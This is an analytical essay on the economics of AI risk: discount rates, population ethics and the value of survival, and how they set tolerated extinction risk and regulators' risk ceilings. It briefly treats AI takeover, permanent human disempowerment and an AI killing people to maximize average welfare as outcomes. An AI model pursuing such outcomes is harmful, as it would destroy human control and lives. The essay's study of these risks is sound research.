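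Among the views of population that MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes is the critical-level view, which counts only welfare above some positive level. Applied to each year of life for simplicity, a critical level of k lowers every year's utility by k. The gain from a singularity stays at 25 units, but the loss from extinction shrinks, so

tolerated risk = 0.5 / (7 − k).

The tolerated risk is the familiar 7.1% when k is zero and 12.5% when k is 3, which is half of today's utility. When k is 6, a year at today's American living standards adds nothing to the total, and the tolerated risk is 50%.

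### Adding up people or averaging them

A planner can add up everyone's welfare or take the average. Growiec and Prettner cover both with a parameter ν, which they use to weight each year's welfare by population to the power ν. If ν is 1, the planner adds up welfare, and if it is 0, the planner averages. With population growth of n a year, the effective discount rate is

r = ρ − νn.

If pure time preference is 2% and the population grows by 1% a year, a planner who averages welfare across people discounts the future at 2% and tolerates a 7.1% risk in exchange for the singularity. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare discounts at 1% and tolerates a 4.8% risk. If the population instead shrinks by 0.5% a year, the second planner's discount rate rises to 2.5% and the tolerated risk to 7.9%.

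This treatment works only if AI doesn't change the number of people. If the singularity also immediately doubled the population, with everyone at the utility ceiling, the tolerated risk would be 54% for a planner who adds up people's utility and 34% for one with ν = 1/2. It would still be 7.1% for a planner who averages utility.

A planner who maximizes average welfare would count no loss if 99% of people died and the survivors lived as well as before. If the last 1% died too, there would be nobody to average over, and the model would value that outcome at zero. Growiec and Prettner themselves warn that an AI told to maximize average welfare might prefer a small population and could even kill people to get it.

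### Whether a population recovers

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a catastrophe killing 99% of people and one killing everyone is greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because only extinction prevents all later generations. This assumes that survivors would eventually rebuild the population. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) tests that assumption against standard models of how many children people have.

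They compare disasters by a long-term value ratio:

ratio = share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost.

Extinction has a ratio of 1, because both shares are 100%. A disaster that kills 10% of people has a ratio close to zero if the population soon recovers, and a ratio of 1 if it stays 10% smaller forever.

The ratio measures how much good an extra dollar of prevention does for someone who cares equally about all generations. It assumes that governments care only about people alive now and have already spent on each danger until another dollar would bring the same benefit, by their standards, whichever danger it went to. Such governments would have spent heavily on the deadliest dangers, so another dollar would reduce those less. If governments neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, preventing extinction does more good per dollar than the ratio implies.

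Suppose half of all workers die while land and machines survive. Each survivor has twice as much to work with, so wages and wealth rise. The three models disagree about what happens next:

| Model | What determines family size | Long-run effect of a disaster that kills only people |
|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Income, with natural resources as the limit | The population recovers |
| Social norms | Ideas about the right family size | The population stays smaller by the same proportion |
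| Barro-Becker | Income, and the wages parents lose while raising children | Partial recovery after losses below 13%, further decline after larger ones |

In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic account of modern fertility, higher wages let parents afford more children but also make time away from work more expensive. Alexandrie and Eden find that the second effect is stronger after large losses. The ratio peaks above 1, for disasters that kill about 35% of people. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this calibration.

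Their result for disasters that also destroy capital is more robust. A nuclear war that killed half of all people and destroyed half of all capital would leave wages unchanged, so survivors would have no economic reason to have larger families. In a summary of the 2025 version, Alexandrie writes that none of the three models predicts a recovery if natural resources also shrink in the same proportion.

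The same reasoning can also favor saving lives today over spending on biosecurity. Saving a life with mosquito nets costs around $5,000, and giving that person's region an average share of the world's capital costs about $40,000 more. If the person's descendants then reproduce at the same rate as everyone else, the population is permanently larger. With 10²⁴ expected future lives, $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion lives, more than 1,000 times an earlier estimate for biosecurity.

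The enormous number of future lives multiplies both sides of this comparison, so it doesn't affect the result. The result does depend on the assumption that one extra family line keeps its share of the population for as long as humanity exists. Alexandrie and Eden present the calculation only as an illustration and mention cloning and mind uploading as technologies that could make this assumption false.

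A ratio of 1 means that losing half of humanity shrinks the future by half instead of eliminating it, so that loss is not as bad as extinction.

### How much of its potential a surviving future achieves

MacAskill thinks humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. The best feasible future here means one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is 10% as good if it is as valuable as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

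With survival at 80% and quality at 10%, removing all extinction risk would gain

0.2 × 10% = 2% of the best future's value.

Raising quality to 100% and leaving the risk alone would gain

0.8 × 90% = 72%,

which is 36 times as much. If survival is 99% likely and quality only 1%, the factor is 9,801. *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a supplement to the series, also gives a milder case, with survival at 65% and quality at 50%, in which the factor is only 1.9.

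In one of the essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain why quality might be so low. They imagine a hundred billion happy, free people with no war and little suffering. Even this future could lose most of its potential value without anyone in it noticing. For example, people might own vast numbers of digital minds and treat them as software, or civilization might stay in one solar system when it could have filled a galaxy.

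In one illustrative model, the value of a surviving future is the product of several factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores 0.03, and only about one in a thousand scores 0.48 or more, because a single low factor makes the product low even if the others are high. The result depends heavily on the number of factors. Ten would lower the average to 0.001 and 20 to 0.000001, and nobody knows the right number or whether the factors are independent.

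The quality of the future affects the decision to adopt AI only if AI changes that quality. If the future is worth 10% as much as the best possible one with or without AI, the 10% cancels out, just as the length of the future does in Jones's simple model. An AI that raised the quality from 10% to 12.5% would justify a 20% risk of extinction, and one that guaranteed the best future would justify a 90% risk. An AI that lowered the quality to 8% would justify no risk unless it had other benefits.

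Jones's limits are far lower for better years alone, at most one in seven with γ = 2, because the ceiling there applies only to one person's consumption. MacAskill's scale also includes the number of people, the treatment of other minds and anything else that makes a future good. A planner can therefore accept that consumption has a ceiling and still think almost all of the future's possible value is missing.

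The quality of the future may also be correlated with the risk of catastrophe. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Trammell, imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a quality of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, while a badly run one has a quality of 1% and a 38% risk. If a policy prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future it saves has an expected quality of only 1.9%. A model that gives every rescued future the average quality of 10% would overstate the benefit of safety work about fivefold.

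### Replies to the low estimate of quality

The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction. Its author thinks such futures are easy to imagine, for instance if people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. Omitting them is a serious flaw in a cost-benefit model, because a chance of them lowers the value of survival and could make it negative.

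Other replies concern how much people can do to improve the quality of the future. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* argues that hardly any present action has predictable effects trillions of years from now, which is a reason to focus on extinction. MacAskill concedes that work on quality is probably harder to succeed at, so he claims only that it is roughly as important as work on survival.

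In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi criticize Bostrom's principle that people who want to improve humanity's long-term prospects should prioritize reducing existential risk above all else. They argue that the principle assumes nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. They expect more futures to fall in between, because institutions and values that are better or worse by degrees could become permanent this century. A commenter on the paper's forum version replies that a weaker assumption is more plausible, namely that most bad choices that become permanent would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been.

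In an online discussion of *Better Futures*, Moorhouse points out that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best need not be bleak. Today's world without its pain and harm might be worth no more. Someone deciding whether to risk such a future needs to know how its value compares with extinction, however far it falls short of the best.

### When a catastrophe leaves something behind

Let K be the value of whatever remains after a catastrophe, and shorten V(without) and V(with) from the decision rule to V₀ and V_AI. Going ahead is better if

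(1 − risk) × V_AI + risk × K > V₀.

Solving for the risk gives

tolerated risk = (V_AI − V₀) / (V_AI − K).

The rule applies when K is below V₀. If K is above V₀, even the catastrophe is better than forgoing AI, so any level of risk passes the cost-benefit test. The next table shows the results for an AI that makes the future 1.5 times as valuable and for Jones's singularity at a 2% discount rate.

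| Value of what remains (K) | AI future worth 1.5 × V₀ | Jones's singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × V₀ | 83% | 43% |
| 0.5 × V₀ | 50% | 13% |
| 0 | 33% | 7.1% |
| −V₀ | 20% | 3.7% |
| −10 × V₀ | 4.3% | 0.7% |

If the future is as bad as the present is good, the tolerated risk for the singularity falls by roughly half. Much worse futures lower it much further, and the formula sets no limit on how bad they can be.

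A longer horizon can raise the tolerated risk of a recoverable catastrophe without raising that of extinction. Suppose that AI makes every year 1.5 times as good, that there is no discounting, and that a catastrophe halves the population for a century, after which it recovers fully. Over the first 100 years, K is half of V₀ and the tolerated risk is 50%. Over 1,000 years, K rises to 95% of V₀ and the tolerated risk to 91%. If the population never recovers, the tolerated risk is 50% over both horizons, and for extinction it is 33% over both. The choice between Alexandrie and Eden's population models therefore matters to a planner with a long horizon but not to one who stops after a century.

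### Survival without control

Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as AI doom, alongside extinction. People would still be alive, but AI would make the important decisions and nobody could reverse that. But their welfare calculations give doom a value of zero, as if everyone had died.

Their own utility function would give a very different answer if disempowered people kept today's consumption forever. In the central case, the tolerated risk of disempowerment would be 73%, compared with 0.28% for extinction. In Jones's singularity scenario, the same assumption makes K equal to 300 units and raises the tolerated risk from 7.1% to 50%. These calculations are new. They don't show that disempowerment is harmless, because both utility functions measure only consumption and give no weight to freedom or control over one's life. A modeler who thinks these matter has to choose K directly.

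If disempowerment also made people poor, the result would again depend on the zero point. With γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a year at $4,000 of consumption a utility of −3. K is then −150 units, and the tolerated risk of disempowerment is 5%, lower than the tolerated risk of extinction. Someone who believes that people at that income have lives worth living should reject both this result and the use of a curve fitted to Americans.

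### What AI successors might be worth

In Growiec and Prettner's model, AI may keep producing after humanity is gone, in the extreme case by making paperclips. They count none of this output because their measure of welfare includes only human beings. Bostrom's calculation for people alive today also excludes such output.

MacAskill's less strict definition gives extinction a value of zero only if no morally valuable successor replaces humanity, and a society run by AI systems could in principle achieve a near-best future. Suppose a planner thinks an AI that wiped out humanity would have a 20% chance of creating a civilization worth V₀ and would otherwise create nothing of value. K is then 0.2 × V₀, and the tolerated risk in the table's first example rises from 33% to 38%.

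Forethought's supplement accepts that an AI takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero, so it counts any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a failure to survive, on a scale where the best future is 100%. This margin makes little difference if an ordinary surviving future is worth 10%, because K can be at most one hundredth of V₀. If an ordinary surviving future is worth only 1%, K can be as much as a tenth of V₀, and the tolerated risk in the same example rises to 36%.

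Other successors are possible if a disaster kills only humans. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilization. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. A pandemic might therefore leave a more valuable future than an AI that spread through space and used the resources these successors would have needed. Counting the loss to aliens could make K strongly negative for such an AI. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this by changing the baseline to a takeover by non-sentient AIs that spread and pursue a worthless goal, which sets K for that outcome back to zero.

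## Reasons given for choosing one horizon over another

Authors rarely defend their horizon at length. Many choose one because it keeps the mathematics simple, and a reader can reject that reason without disagreeing about morality. Others appeal to what people can predict, what voters will accept or what people today owe to later generations. In recent work on AI, some authors try to avoid the question by controlling risk without assigning a value to survival.

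### Keeping the mathematics manageable

An infinite horizon with a constant discount rate gives short formulas, because the future looks the same from every date. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this setup to study two AI firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. They choose the profit formula "to simplify the analysis", so that dates differ only in the state of safety.

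If both firms keep exactly level with safety, the value of their future per unit of today's profit is

1 / (r − g(α − β)),

where r is the discount rate, α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that r is greater than α − β, which keeps the total finite even if both firms race forever without a disaster.

That assumption suits firms, whose investors discount future profits, but it would suit human lives badly. If racing raised both firms' profits by 10% a year, r would have to exceed 10%, and a life 50 years from now would count for less than 1% of a life today. Jones chose the −0.45% behind the 91% tolerated risk for the same reason.

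An end date also keeps totals finite, and the annuity factor A(r,H) is hardly more complicated than 1/r. Convenience is therefore a weak reason to report results for only one horizon in a model with a single planner, but a better one in a model of rivals. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms may hold back now because they fear mutual racing later. This threat would weaken as a known end date approached. The endless horizon in their model partly reflects the realistic assumption that no firm knows which round is the last.

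### How far ahead anyone can predict

A more serious reason to stop counting effects after some date is that nobody knows how today's choices will affect the world in a thousand years. The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should largely determine what people do now.

Tarsney considers an action that makes the world more likely to be in some good state, such as containing a civilization. Later events can cancel the difference, since another catastrophe might destroy the civilization anyway, or a new civilization might arise where the first had died out. If such events have a constant yearly probability, the expected effect of the action shrinks exponentially over time.

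This supports a gradual decline rather than a cutoff. For a constant stream of benefits, a decline of 1% a year and a 100-year limit both give a total weight of 100 years. Between years 100 and 101, the weight falls from 37% to 36% with the decline and from 100% to zero with the limit. In Jones's singularity scenario with γ = 2 and no other discounting, the tolerated risk is 4.8% with the decline and 6.2% with the limit.

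Extinction also lasts longer than most effects of policy. Suppose a surviving civilization dies out at a yearly rate q, and a new one would replace an extinct one at a yearly rate z. Surviving today raises the chance that a civilization exists t years from now by e^(−(q+z)t). Summed over all future years, this comes to 1/(q+z) extra years of civilization. If q is 0.1% and a replacement takes 100,000 years on average, survival adds 990 years, almost as many as the 1,000 it would add without replacement. Replacement matters only if civilizations last a very long time. If q is one in a million, replacement cuts the benefit of survival from a million years to about 91,000.

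The limits of forecasting apply more strongly to the benefits of AI. For a planner who counts 1,000 years of the singularity without discounting, expecting a 1% chance each year that the extra wealth from AI disappears lowers the tolerated risk from 0.7% to 0.5%. Stopping both counts after a century because the future is hard to predict would instead raise it to 6.2%.

Uncertainty about whether life in later centuries will be good justifies valuing those centuries at zero only if the good and bad possibilities exactly balance. Suppose each year after the first century has a 60% chance of being worth 7 units, the ceiling in Jones's example, and a 40% chance of being worth −7. Each such year has an expected value of 1.4 units, so 900 of them have an expected value of 1,260 units, compared with at most 700 for the first century.

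Tarsney concludes that a planner who simply maximizes expected value has a strong case for focusing on the far future, but that on some plausible views of what lies ahead, this case depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

### Small chances of enormous futures

Suppose that civilization will almost certainly last 1,000 years but has a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a trillion. Its expected lifespan is then about a million years, and 99.9% of that comes from the one-in-a-million chance. Without discounting, including this chance lowers the tolerated risk for the singularity from 0.7% to 0.0007%. Philosophers call a willingness to let such tiny chances determine decisions "fanaticism". Thorstad points out that continuing danger shortens the expected future. This makes vast futures less likely, but they may still dominate the calculation if a planner gives them any probability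 at all.

Limiting the horizon prevents this. A limit of one million years would reduce the expected duration to about 1,001 years, because the unlikely future could then contribute only one year. A limit of 100 years would also remove 900 years that the planner considers almost certain. Fear of fanaticism therefore supports a very distant limit, but not one of 100 years.

Planners could ignore any probability below some threshold. The result then depends on how finely they divide the possibilities, since a million separate outcomes with a one-in-a-million chance each can add up to a certainty. They could also cap the value of the whole future, but once that value was close to the cap, they would refuse even a tiny extra risk to gain enormously many additional good lives.

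Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that any theory must sometimes give up a sure good for a minuscule chance of something vast, sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a minuscule risk, or rank options inconsistently. Hayden Wilkinson accepts the first of these in *In Defence of Fanaticism*, arguing that the alternatives are worse.

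AI researchers' median estimates of the danger from AI are 5% or 10%, so the probability is not tiny. The dispute is only about how much the future is worth if humanity survives.

### Whether later people count less

The moral objection to any cutoff goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". He allowed one exception, for uncertainty about how actions will affect later people and whether those people will exist. In his 1928 paper on saving, Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments compared with earlier ones.

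In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in the Australian government, points out that at a discount rate of 5%, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. He accepts rates of 3% to 5% for comparing incomes but thinks few people would accept what they imply for lives.

Another problem with a fixed end date is that it counts year 100 fully and year 101 not at all. Suppose an AI would bring a small benefit now and certain extinction in 101 years. A government that always looks exactly 100 years ahead would accept it. A year later, the first year of the loss would fall within its 100-year horizon, and each year after that would add another. The government would come to regret its decision for reasons it could have foreseen.

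A modeler can defend the end date as only an approximation. This defense works for damages that discounting has made small by then, but not for extinction when the discount rate is close to zero.

Derek Parfit considered several defenses of discounting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), including uncertainty, the greater wealth of later people and the sacrifices that impartiality might demand. He answered that none of these depends on time itself, so a planner should count each one directly. If a sacrifice is too large, he argued, people should say that no generation has to make it, instead of saying that later deaths matter less.

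The economist Kenneth Arrow defended some discounting in a 1999 essay. He found it reasonable to treat all generations alike but thought that this could require unacceptably high rates of saving. The required rate depends on the model. In the small growth model used earlier, a planner who doesn't discount saves a third of output, whether the horizon is 100 years or 10,000. Spending on safety can be higher. In Jones's spending model with consistent units, counting about 8,000 years of later births raised the best safety budget to 49% of GDP.

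Bostrom drew a different lesson from impartiality in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If humanity could one day settle much of the reachable universe, every year of delay in doing so prevents an enormous number of good lives. But the resources would last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny share of them, while extinction would lose all of them. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

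The ten million years are 1% of a billion. By the same reasoning, a planner who counts 1,000 years would accept a delay of about ten years to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and a planner who counts a century would accept one year. Even then, Bostrom noted that people who care only about those already alive should put more weight on speed, and the 2026 paper on timing takes their perspective.

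### What voters would accept

Parfit's answer leaves open how much a government may ask of its citizens. Shulman and Thornley think a government that based its policy on the overwhelming importance of future generations would ask too much. Such a government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Shulman and Thornley call the policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning no democratic government could adopt and maintain it.

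Their objection does not assume that future people lack value. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already justifies large spending for the sake of people alive today, and would add whatever citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice set some precedent for this when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

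If Americans would each pay $5 a year for refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild civilization, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Basing spending on what present citizens would pay in effect lets them choose the terminal value. Suppose ten years of these payments, $50 a person, lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Citizens who would pay at most that much would be valuing all later generations at $50,000 per person now alive, less than 1% of the $7 million that Shulman and Thornley use as a low value for a single life.

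In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh raises the opposite concern, that asking present voters how much the future matters leaves out the people with the most to lose. Unborn people cannot vote, bargain or buy insurance, so their interests enter policy only through the values of people now alive. Parfit made the related point that a government may have to follow its citizens' preferences even if those preferences are wrong.

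Voters' views can also change. Shulman and Thornley cite an experiment in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those told to assume that future life would be much better than today's.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would remove almost as much existential risk as one based on future generations, because the best safety projects are justified on either basis and each further project removes less risk. In their hypothetical example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of destroying civilization's potential, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but then halving the other removes only another 0.25.

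This argument is convincing for safety budgets but doesn't apply to the decision to adopt AI. In Bostrom's model, a planner who counts only present people can tolerate a 44% risk even at a 3% discount rate, and much more without discounting. Someone who counts later generations may tolerate less than 1%. Considering ever weaker projects doesn't reconcile these answers, so anyone making the democratic argument has to settle whose values decide.

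The argument from citizens' preferences doesn't favor any particular date. It combines the principle that governments should respect those preferences with a prediction about what voters will support, and both allow a long horizon if people want one.

### Limiting risk without valuing survival

A regulator might hope to avoid these disputes by setting a ceiling on risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies a ceiling on the monthly risk of losing control of AI, combined with a 12-month limit on any delay. The forecasting group AI Futures Project has suggested a ceiling of 1% a month for each company. Gan's calibrated ceiling is about 1.6% per company, or 4.9% for three companies together.

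Gan chooses that number so that a developer who meets the ceiling uses exactly the 12 months allowed, given a certain productivity of safety research. It isn't based on any estimate of what survival is worth. The 12 months are the time a rival would need to catch up, so a larger lead would make a stricter ceiling possible even if the future were worth no more. Because the deadline is absolute, the rule also treats losing the lead as worse than any danger below the ceiling.

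The horizon also matters because it determines how long the ceiling applies. A ceiling of 4.9% a month for 30 months allows a total risk of up to 77%, although the policies Gan simulates stay far below this. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human experts in every field. If a risk of 1% a month continued for ten years, the total would be 70%.

Estimating the losses from safety work also requires choosing a horizon. Under one policy, the developer spends the first year using all its computing power for safety research. It then reaches every later stage of development a year late, and customers get nothing until it finishes in month 30. Customers lose all the value of AI services over two years but only 13% over five.

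Gan doesn't convert risk into lost services, but a regulator who picks a policy does so implicitly. If safety research is as productive as the calibration assumes, the policy just described leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe. Another policy gives up only 4.1% of five-year services but leaves an 8% risk. The safer policy gives up an extra 8.9% of services to remove six percentage points of risk. Choosing the riskier one makes sense only if survival is worth less than about one and a half times the value of five years of AI services.

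In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan limits delay and lost services but sets no ceiling on risk. Without the limit on lost services, a regulator who cared only about risk would accept any loss of services for any reduction in risk. The limit therefore takes the place of a terminal value.

The next table gives the value of survival that each budget implies, starting from a 75% risk at full speed. Each budget is a share of the services that customers would receive during an 18-month takeoff. The risks are the lowest that Gan found when assuming that, after the takeoff, customers can use all the computing power that research on stronger models no longer needs. The last column is a new calculation from these figures.

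| Service budget | Risk of catastrophe | Implied value of survival, in months of AI services |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 9 to 24 |
| 34.5% | 34% | 24 to 49 |
| 69.1% | 21% | At least 49 |

Moving from the first budget to the second means giving up about 4.1 months of services to lower the risk by 17 percentage points. A regulator who stops at the first budget acts as if survival were worth less than about 24 months of services (4.1/0.17).

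The implied value of survival also depends on the initial risk. If the risk at full speed is 5% instead of 75%, the smallest budget lowers it only to 2.6%. That budget is then worthwhile only if survival is worth at least seven years of AI services, instead of nine months. A regulator who keeps the same budget while estimates of the danger change is therefore implicitly changing the value placed on the future.

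The method still has an advantage, because some choices don't depend on what survival is worth. With the smallest budget and no delay, spreading safety work evenly leaves a risk of 58%, while doing more of it early leaves 51%. Customers lose the same amount either way, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should prefer doing more of the work early. People who disagree about future generations can also agree on a ceiling for different reasons.

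*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses another substitute for the value of survival. Each of three competing companies has a "terminal stake", the commercial value it keeps if no catastrophe occurs. In the main example, the competing companies get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximizes their combined payoff extends the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the risk to about 4%.

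The common rule doesn't depend on the size of the combined stake, because delay and catastrophe both reduce the stake in proportion to its size. The stake cancels in the same way in Jones's simple model. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, the companies should slow down as long as another month lowers the cumulative risk by more than 0.25 percentage points (strictly, by more than 0.0025 of hazard).

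Gan notes that the common rule is not the best for society, since it leaves out everything that people outside the companies would lose. If those losses were nine times the companies' stake and didn't depend on when AI arrived, another month of delay would be worthwhile for a reduction in risk of only about 0.025 points. To find the best pace for society, a regulator would again have to value what a catastrophe destroys.

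### A minister's approach

Leigh uses several of these arguments in a lecture for the Australian Treasury without choosing between them. The lecture's formula adds up discounted welfare forever, multiplying it by a survival term that falls from one to zero at extinction, when society loses its "entire continuation value". Leigh criticizes a 5% discount rate for lives but doesn't propose another, so the formula can't determine how much risk to tolerate.

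Leigh also argues that governments should spend more on safety even if future people are given no weight, and cites Jones's figures of 1% and more than 8% of GDP. Those figures depend on the mismatch between years and decades in Jones's model. Shulman and Thornley's calculation supports the same conclusion better.

Leigh suggests that governments ask how each new technology affects extinction risk, as well as jobs and growth. A society that doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has made "a much less impressive bargain" than one would think from its national accounts. Leigh doesn't say when such a bargain becomes unacceptable, and the answer can depend on the time horizon.

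Suppose AI doubles consumption at once, the economy grows at 2% a year with or without it, and the one-time risk of extinction rises from 1% to 2%. With γ = 2 and no discounting, the added risk is worth accepting if the calculation covers 100 years, but not if it covers 1,000.
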